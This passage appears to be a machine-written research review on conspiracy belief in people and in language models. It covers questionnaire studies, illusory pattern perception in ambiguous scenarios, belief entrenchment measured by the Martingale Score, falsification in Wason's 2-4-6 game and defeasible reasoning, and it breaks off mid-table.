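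Of the 796 people in the first study, 224 rejected the official account of Diana's death. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 3.68 for the claim that the government had killed her and 1.31 for the claim that she had faked her death. Most had chosen one alternative, as anyone with a consistent view would. Among people who rejected the official account of climate change, the Dutch study found a positive correlation (0.33) between believing that it was happening without human influence and believing that it wasn't happening at all. But on average they agreed only with the first claim (4.26) and were close to neutral on the second (2.94).

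Uncertainty can also lead someone to give two rival theories more credence without contradiction. Suppose one person gives the official account of bin Laden's death a credence of 0.9 and each of the two alternatives 0.05. A more suspicious person might give the official account 0.4 and each alternative 0.3. The second person finds both alternatives more likely, yet their credences still add up to 1. Someone who has ruled out the official account has to divide all their credence between the alternatives, so they can raise one only by lowering the other. This matches the general pattern that van Prooijen and colleagues found, including the positive correlations among Dutch participants who were unsure what had happened.

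Van Prooijen and colleagues did find a small number of people who endorse real contradictions, and psychologists in Serbia have studied this tendency as "doublethink". *Inconsistent yet unyielding*, a set of studies with 1,635 Serbian participants, found that people who showed more doublethink also tended to process information more intuitively and superficially. But in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić and colleagues (2019) found that Serbian participants were more likely to endorse two theories that were unlikely to both be true than two that could not both be true. A researcher who looks for this trait in a language model should therefore check whether the model affirms both claims, since a correlation between its ratings could have the same innocent explanation.

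The problem may extend to theories that don't contradict each other. Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that people who reject every conspiracy theory also inflate the correlations between unrelated ones. In Goertzel's survey, the strongest correlations, up to 0.78, were between three theories about AIDS, each rejected by 73% to 82% of respondents.

### A network of beliefs or a single disposition

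The correlations that remain have two main explanations. According to the network explanation, beliefs support one another directly, as Goertzel supposed. According to the disposition explanation, a single underlying tendency, such as conspiracy mentality, produces all the beliefs, much as flu can cause both a fever and a cough without either causing the other.

The explanations differ in what should happen when one belief changes. Suppose someone gives up the Moon theory after seeing photographs of the landing sites. If beliefs form a network, the person's other theories should weaken too, especially those that relied on NASA being dishonest. If a single disposition produces the beliefs, the other theories should stay as strong as before unless something also makes the person less suspicious in general. Researchers can't easily change one belief in a person while holding everything else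 constant, but they can attempt something similar in a language model by fine-tuning it.

Surveys can still test the explanations indirectly. If a single disposition accounts for all the correlations between beliefs, the correlation between any two beliefs should equal the product of their correlations with the disposition. Two beliefs that correlate with the disposition at 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate with each other at 0.56, whatever their subjects. A network allows for less regular patterns, such as two theories about vaccines being more closely related than this rule permits.

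Williams, Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Why are beliefs in different conspiracy theories positively correlated across individuals?*, compared the two models using answers from 1,553 American adults. The network model fitted better on both criteria they had set in advance. Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, in *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, used two national surveys to examine beliefs in 27 theories. They found several dimensions with smaller groupings inside them, which is also hard to explain with a single disposition. But neither result proves that one belief changes another, because several separate dispositions, such as distrust of doctors and distrust of politicians, could produce the same uneven pattern.

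Experiments can test cause and effect more directly. Trella and colleagues gave 199 British adults an article that either affirmed or denied specific theories, including one about the 9/11 attacks. Those who read the affirming version scored slightly higher on conspiracy mentality but were not significantly more likely to believe other conspiracy theories.

The effects were much larger for theories about a fictional country called Bimboolia, about which participants had no previous opinions. People who first read general statements, such as that secret organisations influence its politics, rated specific theories about the country about 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale than people who hadn't. Others read five specific theories, such as that a deadly virus was a biological weapon from a laboratory, and became more suspicious of Bimboolia in general. Both reactions are reasonable if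 a person knows nothing else about a country. They also suggest that both explanations could be partly right, because a specific theory can strengthen a general suspicion, which then makes other theories more believable.

### How beliefs change over time

Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens outside experiments by surveying 498 people in Australia and New Zealand every month for seven months, and then 978 people in those countries and the United Kingdom every month for thirteen. When someone's belief in one theory rose, their belief in others was on average slightly higher a month later. A lasting tendency to be suspicious could not produce this result, because the method compared each person with their own usual level of belief. Most of the effects in the first study were a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2025, *New research supports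 the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking*).

Even this small effect depends on the statistical model. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reanalyses the same data with several other models. Some give a positive effect, some a negative effect and some no effect. News events may also have raised belief in several theories at slightly different times, and none of these methods can fully rule that out.

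Bale (2026), in *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, found little change across 25 monthly surveys of 986 people. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in conspiracy mentality and 96% of the variation in specific beliefs, although Imhoff and colleagues had expected the general mentality to be more stable. Few participants believed some of the theories, so part of the stability may come from people who firmly rejected a theory every month. Stability also doesn't settle whether a disposition or a network links the beliefs. A disposition that rarely changes would keep beliefs steady, but so would a network in which the other beliefs support any that starts to weaken.

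People who post about conspiracies online appear to change much faster. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) studied 7.6 million posts from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic by 7,416 users of the social network X, all of whom had posted one of two hashtags calling the virus a hoax. They used language models to identify when each user first endorsed any of 15 conspiracy theories.

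Immediately after first endorsing a conspiracy theory, users endorsed another at nearly 20 times the rate of users who had not yet endorsed any. The rate took about 17 days to return to its starting level after a first endorsement, and about 38 days after a seventh. Users tended to move between theories with similar content. They entered a new group of theories at roughly half the rate at which they took up another theory from a group they already knew, but after entering a new group, they endorsed its other theories more quickly.

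Tschofenig and colleagues then tried to reproduce this pattern in simulations. When each endorsement briefly made simulated users more receptive to every theory, they endorsed theories faster but did not favour similar ones. They did both when each endorsement instead moved a user's outlook closer to the theory endorsed. This supports a version of the network explanation in which beliefs spread mainly to related subjects.

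However, the researchers observed what people posted, not what they believed. A user may have believed several related theories for years and posted about them all in one week. The most suspicious users may also have endorsed theories earliest and most often, which would make the rate appear to rise with each endorsement. The surveys are better evidence about belief in a broader population, and they suggest that for most people, believing one conspiracy theory has little effect on whether they believe another.

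### What conspiracy texts have in common

The writing that language models learn from may connect conspiracy theories to one another more closely than most readers do. *The content and spread of conspiracy theories* (Miani, 2023) describes the Language of Conspiracy Corpus (LOCO), which Miani built with Thomas Hills and Adrian Bangerter. Its 88 million words come from conspiracy texts and from ordinary texts included for comparison. The conspiracy texts emphasize deception, power and dominance more than the ordinary ones do.

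In a 2022 study based on LOCO, Miani, Hills and Bangerter found that conspiracy texts were more interconnected than other texts, covered a wider mix of topics and were more similar to one another. For example, an article against vaccines might also discuss Bill Gates, phone masts and the media, while an article against phone masts might discuss Gates, the media and vaccines. Each covers many topics, largely the same ones. Two ordinary articles about vaccines and phone masts would have much less in common. In a further study, Miani found that conspiracy texts were more original in their associations than other texts but less appropriate to their context.

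Miani considers the 2022 results strong evidence of an overall conspiracy worldview. They do show that writers of conspiracy texts habitually connect one alleged plot with others. But a writer may mention several plots to attract more readers, and may mention two theories together without using one as evidence for the other. A language model could learn from such texts that a passage about vaccines often leads to one about Bill Gates, and continue a user's text accordingly, without becoming more likely to assert either theory when asked about it directly.

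## Do models favour conspiratorial explanations when asked?

The simplest way to test what a language model asserts about secret plots is to give it the questionnaires that psychologists give people. Models that answered them tended to agree that the public doesn't hear the truth and to reject stories about aliens. These scores are hard to interpret because a model can agree with a statement for reasons unrelated to conspiratorial thinking. Researchers have also described an ambiguous coincidence to models and asked whether the events were connected. This tests more directly whether models treat coincidences as planned, and most of the models reported stronger connections than people did.

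### A survey of 126 statements

In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) combined four questionnaires, including the one by Bruder and colleagues, and removed duplicates to leave 126 statements. They sorted these into five themes: hidden truth, the absence of coincidences, the power of secret groups, mistrust of science, and UFOs. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then rated the statements one at a time from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The models were Gemma 3, Qwen3, Mistral Small and a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards.

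Average agreement was 3.8 for statements about hidden truth and 3.4 for statements about the absence of coincidences. It was close to neutral or lower for secret groups and mistrust of science, and only 2.2 for UFOs. Qwen3 was the most sceptical model, and the Gemma model without safeguards agreed most. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject well-known theories but pay less attention to general suspicion.

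An earlier study, *Behind the Screen* (Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly, 2024), found a similar contrast in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Each model answered a 15-item conspiracy questionnaire 100 times. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.31 out of 5 and GPT-4 averaged 2.44, close to the 2.22 of a human sample. But GPT-4 averaged 4.18 on statements about the control of information and 1.41 on statements about aliens. Both models date from early 2023, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

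Corso and colleagues also compared their models with the people in Bruder and colleagues' study, after converting the human scores to the same five-point scale. Two of their converted figures are slightly too low, so the human scores below come from the original averages.

| Statement | People answering in English | People answering in Turkish | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important events | 4.20 | 4.54 | 3.9 |
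| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.25 | 4.47 | 3.9 |
| Government agencies closely monitor everyone | 2.56 | 2.49 | 3.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.79 | 3.8 |

People agreed more than the models did that politicians hide their motives. The models agreed much more than the English-speaking volunteers only on the last statement, where their level of agreement was almost the same as the Turkish speakers'. Whether the models seem unusually suspicious therefore depends on which people they are compared with.

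The comparison is rough for other reasons too. Bruder and colleagues asked people how likely each statement was, while the models rated their agreement. The models' scores also appear to be averages for a whole theme, since the two statements about hidden truth have the same score, and so do the two about power. The comparison gives 3.8 for the absence of coincidences, although the overall result was 3.4.

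### Adding beliefs to the prompt

In another experiment, Corso and colleagues wrote a prompt describing a person who believed statements from one theme, such as "The public is misled in order to hide great evil." They then asked the model to predict that person's responses to statements from the other themes or to held-back statements from the same theme. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five conspiracy themes, but answers to deliberately irrelevant questions barely changed.

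This shows that models can imitate a conspiracy believer on request. Corso and colleagues accept that such a model is following instructions, but are concerned about safety because the models complied so readily. The answers were partly right as predictions about people, since someone who believes one conspiracy theory is more likely to believe another. But the correlations between these beliefs are often weak, as Goertzel's survey showed, so a model that predicts strong agreement on every theme is describing a stereotype.

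The prompts also slightly raised scores on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider other opinions and evidence against one's own beliefs. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that people with higher scores are less likely to believe conspiracy theories, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.48 depending on the sample and questionnaire. If the prompts had reproduced the mindset of human believers, the scores should have fallen.

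Corso and colleagues suggest that the models associated a preference for alternative explanations with being open-minded. The rise might also be due to how the questionnaire was scored. Some statements in open-mindedness questionnaires express closed-mindedness, such as that certain beliefs are too important to abandon no matter how good the case against them is. Researchers normally reverse the scores for these statements, but Corso and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they didn't, a model that agreed more with the closed-minded statements would appear more open-minded.

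Such a questionnaire is a poor guide even to how people treat evidence against their own views. Stanovich and Toplak found that it predicts performance on many reasoning tasks but not whether people avoid favouring their own side. They suspect that people who agree that beliefs should change with the evidence are often thinking of a belief they could easily give up. A model could likewise endorse the rules of good reasoning and still break them when defending a particular theory.

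### Agreement bias

Agreement counts as conspiratorial on all five of Bruder and colleagues' statements, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything will get a high score. Psychologists can detect this by including reversed statements, such as "the public usually learns the truth about important events". If F is a respondent's average rating of the ordinary statements and R is their average rating of the reversed ones, then on a five-point scale:

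attitude = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose one model rates the ordinary statements 3.8 and the reversed ones 2.2. Its attitude score is 3.8 and its response bias is 0, so it favours the conspiratorial view. If another model rates both kinds 3.8, its attitude score is a neutral 3 and its response bias is 0.8. A questionnaire without reversed statements would give both models the same score.

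These formulas come from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), which compared 56 models' answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the ordinary statements about a trait usually agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with the ordinary statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones.

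Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number in reply to every statement. Commercial models showed less response bias than open-weight ones, but they still showed some. Models' answers looked very consistent on questionnaires with few or no reversed statements, but this consistency vanished when half the statements were reversed. A score that looks reliable can therefore still reflect response bias.

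Subtracting a standard amount can't correct a conspiracy score, because models can be biased towards agreeing or towards answering "no". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a test of three models in which the bias towards agreement reached 1.5 scale points. But in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts and found that, in English, changing a neutral choice into a yes-or-no question made all five answer "no" more often. Four of them also did so when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement.

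Corso and colleagues' models scored 3.8 on hidden truth and 2.2 on UFOs. Agreement bias alone can't easily explain this gap, because a model that agreed with everything would have scored highly on both. The models distinguished between the themes, even if their overall level of agreement is uncertain.

### Reasonable suspicion and predicted answers

The models may have agreed more with the general statements because those statements are more plausible. Governments classify documents and companies keep trade secrets, so a well-informed person can agree that the public never hears about many important things. The Conspiracy Mentality Scale, one of the four questionnaires that Corso and colleagues used, separates such "rational skepticism" from conspiratorial belief. GPT-4 scored 93% for scepticism and 62% for conspiratorial belief when Weber and colleagues gave it this scale. Corso and colleagues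 grouped their statements by subject, so their hidden-truth theme may combine scepticism with conspiratorial belief.

The wording of the basic survey's prompt is also a problem, because "Predict an answer to the given survey items" doesn't specify whose answer to predict. A model could reasonably respond by guessing what a typical person would say. A score of 3.9 on the statement about politicians would then be a fairly good guess about people and would not show what the model itself asserts. A researcher could test this by asking the same model for its own view and for its estimate of the average person's view.

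In a further experiment, Corso and colleagues described individual survey participants to the models and asked them to predict how each would respond. The predictions moved towards the neutral score of 3, which often meant more agreement with theories that the models had rejected before. The models also predicted more agreement from older, poorer, non-white and Republican participants. Research on people supports parts of this profile, but some studies link conspiracy belief to younger people and others find no effect of age.

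The models' explanations could have been more informative than their scores. Two models might both give UFOs a low rating, one with the explanation that there was no good evidence and the other with the explanation that the government had invented the story as a distraction. But each model gave its score before its explanation, and Corso and colleagues analysed the explanations only for differences in vocabulary between demographic groups. They also discarded Qwen3's written reasoning. So we don't know whether any of the models dismissed evidence in a self-sealing way.

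### Do questionnaires predict what models do?

Researchers disagree about how far human questionnaires can describe a model. *MindShift* (2025) defends the use of a clinical personality test, reporting that large models' scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time when a strong bias was added to the prompt. This shows that a model can recognise which answers fit a description, but not that the answers it gives without the description predict its behaviour.

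*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested that more directly by turning questionnaire statements into practical situations. Across 25 models, answers to the statements poorly predicted what the models did in the matching situations. One possible reason is that a questionnaire makes its purpose obvious, a weakness that *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examines. A model may respond more carefully to a statement it recognises as being about conspiracy theories than it would when summarising a news story.

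More specific questions predict a model's behaviour better, at least under some conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general personality questions with questions about what a model intended to do in a particular task, using 11 models and tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The general questions predicted almost nothing. Within a single conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour in the risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as such questions work for people.

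The link was weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. It remained for implicit bias and partly for honesty, but broke down for sycophancy, which depended heavily on the immediate prompt. This suggests that a model's stated intention sometimes influences its later behaviour only because it is still in the conversation. A conspiracy questionnaire is closer to the general personality questions, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how a model would treat evidence in a later task.

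### Seeing connections in coincidences

Illusory pattern perception means seeing a meaningful relationship that the evidence doesn't support. For example, people may associate rare bad behaviour with a minority group because both stand out, or see a trend in random movements of a share price. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky found in 2008 that people see more such patterns when they lack control. Jan-Willem van Prooijen, Karen Douglas and Clara de Inocencio later linked illusory pattern perception to belief in conspiracies and the supernatural.

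*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted Whitson and Galinsky's experiments for models. In one scenario, you are an office administrator who can see how many emails employees send. The day before you meet your superiors about a promotion, the number of emails between your boss and the coworker beside you jumps. You don't get the promotion. In the other, you own shares in one of three local construction companies. The families of all three owners stay at your spouse's bed and breakfast. Later, all three companies raise their prices sharply, and you make a lot of money as a result.

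After each scenario, people and models rated how far the events might be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for people and 5.37 for the nine models. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24 and Llama 4 Scout 6.46, while a small DeepSeek model, at 4.14, was the only one below the human average. Each model answered 100 times, which makes its average precise for these particular prompts, but those answers are not equivalent to answers from 100 different people.

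Asking the models to think step by step lowered the ratings, but the average was still 11% higher than people's. Mai and colleagues also wrote eight more scenarios and gave all ten to four of the models. In one scenario, a competing restaurant manager speaks to the health inspector shortly before your restaurant fails an inspection. The averages ranged from 4.54 to 6.17, so the result didn't depend on the two original stories. However, in nearly all the new scenarios, someone privately contacts a decision-maker and you then lose something.

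Two other tasks tested whether models preferred whichever group they had read more about. In one, they read about two communities of animals and chose which should provide a teammate. The descriptions listed 18 good acts and 8 bad ones for the larger community, and 9 and 4 for the smaller, which is the same ratio. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, while the models averaged 15%. In a similar choice between two companies, the figures were 40% for people and 31% for models.

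A careful reasoner could prefer the larger community, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct result. Suppose the reasoner starts by treating every possible proportion of good acts as equally likely. After 18 good acts out of 26 in the larger community, the probability that the next act is good is 19/28, or 0.679. After 9 out of 13 in the smaller one, it is 10/15, or 0.667. The difference is tiny, but a reasoner who has to choose should pick the larger community every time.

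A harder version of the task gives stronger evidence of a mistake. The larger community had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, which lowered its probability of a good act to 0.654, while the smaller community's stayed at 0.667. All four models in this version still preferred the larger community, choosing the smaller one 22% to 35% of the time. That choice was wrong on simple proportions, though someone with different starting assumptions could still defend it.

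### Is "uncertain" the right answer?

The same difficulty affects the two ambiguous scenarios. Mai and colleagues count any average above 4 as illusory pattern perception, since neither scenario proves a connection. But a connection can be more likely than not without being proven. When the owners of three competing companies gather in one place and all three later raise their prices, price-fixing is an obvious possibility.

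Suppose a reader starts with a 0.1 probability of price-fixing and thinks the visits and price rises are 20 times as likely if the owners are fixing prices as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 0.69, so a rating of 5 ("somewhat likely") would be reasonable. Another reader might think the visits are only three times as likely under price-fixing, which would give a probability of 0.25 and a lower rating. The scenarios don't contain enough information to show which estimate is right.

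The question also isn't about a plot. A coworker might be connected to your lost promotion because your boss had openly offered them the job, and the emails were about the new role. In real life, an office administrator sees thousands of emails that mean nothing, but a reader of a five-sentence story can usually assume the author mentioned the emails for a reason. Models learn from an enormous number of stories, so they may have learned to make the same assumption.

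People's average rating of 4.34 was significantly above 4, so by Mai and colleagues' standard they also saw a pattern that wasn't there. Comparing models with people avoids choosing a correct rating, but it can't show which judged the evidence better. Showing that would require cases with known answers, including some real conspiracies.

Newer models did not reliably give lower ratings. Among OpenAI's models, the average rating was 4.44 for GPT-3.5, 5.89 for GPT-4o, 5.54 for GPT-5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2. Neither Mai and colleagues' experiments nor the two questionnaire studies tested the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, or any other version of Claude or Gemini.

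### Changing the models' internal features

Mai and colleagues also looked inside three open-weight models for the source of the high ratings. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many signals called features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text, such as words about time or descriptions of good behaviour.

Each model was run with and without a reminder to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty. The reminder lowered the ratings by 17% to 26%. It also made features related to analysis more active and those related to details of the story less active. Some of that increase may simply reflect the analytical language in the reminder itself. A neutral reminder of similar length didn't have the same effect, so length doesn't explain the result, but wording still could.

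The researchers then tried to produce the effect without the reminder. They took the ten features that the reminder had changed most and, while the model wrote its answer, adjusted its activity in the same direction. The average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48 for a Llama model, from 5.12 to 4.04 for a Gemma model and from 4.14 to 3.80 for the DeepSeek model.

In the Llama model, adjusting ten randomly chosen features instead lowered the rating to 5.31, a little over two-fifths of the original effect. Making a random change to the model's activity or reversing the original adjustment had almost no effect. The choice of features therefore mattered, but part of the effect did not depend on it. A stronger adjustment lowered the rating to 4.06 but made 32 of 100 answers unusable.

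These results show that researchers can make a model less ready to connect events without retraining it, but not that its judgement improved. The adjustment might simply have made the models more cautious about everything, and Mai and colleagues don't report whether the adjusted models still gave high ratings when a connection was certain.

### When the evidence points the other way

The study's most informative result about self-sealing reasoning comes from four unadjusted models that received different versions of the evidence. In one version, the timing counted against a connection, because the promotion decision came before the surge in emails and the companies had set their prices before the owners' visits. In another, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on the price rises during their stay.

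| Model | Evidence against a connection | Original story | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models gave much lower ratings when the evidence counted against a connection. GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to the original story and the lowest to this version. A self-sealing reasoner could have kept the rating high by supposing that someone had falsified the dates, or that the emails were part of a cover-up.

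The models did treat the original, ambiguous story as strong evidence. GPT-5.2's rating was 83% of the way from its rating with contrary evidence to its rating with direct proof, and only Qwen2.5 placed the story near the middle. If a rating near the middle was appropriate, most of the models seem to have connected the events too readily. However, they gave lower ratings when shown contrary evidence, so their reasoning was not self-sealing.

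However, each model received the contrary evidence before it had given any opinion, so it had no earlier conclusion to defend by explaining that evidence away. A person who reads the correct dates at the start may judge the story sensibly, yet may resist the same dates after a week of believing that a coworker had betrayed them. Testing a model for this resistance requires giving it the evidence in stages.

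## Do models change their minds when the evidence turns?

Researchers have tested how models treat evidence by letting them state a view, then making them reason further, giving them new facts or objecting to their answers. When models reason alone, they tend to drift towards what they already believed, and some often keep a conclusion after new facts have overturned it. But models also overreact to new data and give up correct answers when a user merely sounds doubtful.

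### The Martingale Score

A coherent reasoner's present credence should give no hint of which way it will change next. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test. They estimated credences in many propositions before and after a step of reasoning, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. (A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.) A positive score means high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model moves further towards what it already believes, which is called belief entrenchment. A negative score means high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the model overreacted to new evidence.

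Suppose three models each start with credences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four propositions and then reason about them:

| Earlier credence | Change in model A | Change in model B | Change in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Martingale Score | +0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |

The average earlier credence is 0.5 and the average change is 0. To find model A's score, multiply each credence's distance from 0.5 by the change, and add the results:

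(−0.3 × −0.05) + (−0.1 × −0.02) + (0.1 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.034

Dividing by the sum of the squared distances, 0.20, gives 0.17. Model B's credences changed more than model A's, but model B scores 0 because its earlier credences don't predict the direction of the changes. A real test needs far more than four propositions.

A positive score isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. A model can get one when its only mistake is that its initial credences are too close to 0.5. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will usually raise its credence in the first group and lower it in the second, which produces a positive slope.

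### What the score found

He et al. had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, forecast real events, consider opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views, and decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some received no special prompt, some were told to doubt their own opinion, and some were told to argue only for what they already believed.

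When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and about 0.10 for ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but the individual scores average 0.057 unless the three negative ones are counted as positive.

These scores are for a single step of reasoning. A slope of 0.10 widens the gap between two credences by a tenth on average. If the slope stayed the same, the gap between credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would grow from 0.2 to about 0.32 after five steps.

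The prompts made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 when the prompt encouraged doubt, 0.075 without a prompt and 0.082 when the prompt told models to support their existing belief. All three negative scores came from the last prompt, although it would be expected to raise scores. Debate removed any significant entrenchment in forecasting, but in paper review the scores were higher with debate, averaging 0.14.

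In forecasting, entrenchment went with lower accuracy. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Combinations with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than 0.25, while those around 0.04 did worse. If the models had merely started too cautiously, moving further in the same direction should have improved their forecasts, so the result counts against that harmless explanation. The researchers could not show the same link in paper review, where the "correct" answer was the conference's often debatable decision.

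The main weakness of the study is how it measured credences. Models report their own confidence unreliably, so GPT-4o read the reasoning and supplied a number for each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each. But GPT-4o's instructions were to give its own opinion as an independent observer, before reading any of the reasoning and again after each step. The score therefore partly measures how easily an argument persuades GPT-4o, and some of the entrenchment may be GPT-4o's rather than the tested model's.

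### Overreaction to new data

The models in that study received no new facts while they reasoned. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied the measure to models that received new evidence as they worked. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models chose experiments over ten rounds. In one task, they combined chemical ingredients and temperatures to find the most productive reaction. After each round they saw the results, which the researchers looked up in published data. Another model then read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed that each ingredient belonged in the best combination.

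Here the slope was negative at every step, meaning the models overreacted to the data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. This happened whether the prompt described the chemistry in full or disguised the task as a puzzle about unrelated objects. Credences inferred from the models' choice of experiments agreed well with those inferred from their reasoning (correlation 0.76), so the models weren't just using dramatic language.

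Akke and colleagues also discovered that errors in reading credences can create a negative slope by themselves. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.5, but the judge misreads it as 0.6 before getting it right at the next step. The data then show a high credence followed by a fall. If the judge first misreads it as 0.4, they show a low credence followed by a rise. For a perfectly coherent reasoner, the slope would be:

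M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the judge's errors and V is the variance of the true credences. In a simulation, a coherent reasoner had a slope of −0.035 with noisy readings. The researchers corrected this by using the reading from one step earlier to estimate the slope, because its error doesn't affect the change they are trying to predict. The simulated reasoner's slope was then 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, while the real models' slopes stayed negative.

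Such errors lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. If GPT-4o's errors were independent from one step to the next, entrenchment was stronger than measured. But GPT-4o rated all the steps in a single reply, so one mistake could easily have affected several ratings.

The two studies' findings are compatible if models become more fixed in their views when they rely only on their own reasoning and overreact when they receive new data. Akke and colleagues favour this explanation, but they also tested newer models on a very different task, which may contribute to the contrast.

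### Looking for a test that could fail

A reasoner can also protect a belief by never looking for evidence against it. Akke and colleagues' models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning but mostly proposed experiments close to those already listed in the prompt.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this habit with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. A person who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so 1-2-3, which breaks the suspected rule, would also have received a "yes" and proved the guess wrong. The six people who named the rule at their first attempt had tried 1.79 triples that broke their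 guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues wrote new rules and ran 80 games with each of eleven model set-ups, counting a model with and without written reasoning as two set-ups. The ratio was between 0.14 and 0.72, so all eleven preferred tests that fitted their guess. The set-ups found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios generally found it more often. But Qwen3-32B found the rule more often with written reasoning than without it (41% of games instead of 33%), even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

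A test that fits a guess can still disprove it, so choosing one isn't necessarily a sign of bias. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no". The ratio is a reasonable measure of bias in these games only because most of the hidden rules were broad.

Two prompts from research on people reduced the bias. The first told the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The second asked it to find two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covered every triple that broke the DAX rule. A triple that broke the model's guess then became an example of something it was looking for. With these prompts, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups that used written reasoning. In the other five, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

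The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen models on tests the models had proposed while following the first prompt. Both then did better without the prompt, including in a different game about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also corrected its answers to mathematics problems more often after being told they were wrong. It eventually solved 60% of the problems from one competition, up from 33%. The larger model's gains in mathematics could have been due to chance.

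### Conclusions that outlive their support

People often draw conclusions from rules that have exceptions. If birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety probably flies, but we should withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models withdraw such conclusions. It used invented words such as "Kitylu" so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts, and revealed one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion still followed.

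After a model answered "yes", the next fact either supported the conclusion or defeated it. The bias gap is the model's accuracy after a supporting fact minus its accuracy after a defeating one. The researchers measured this gap for general rules with exceptions and for properties that pass from broader categories to narrower ones.

| Model | Gap for rules with exceptions | Gap for categories |
|---|---|---|
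| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
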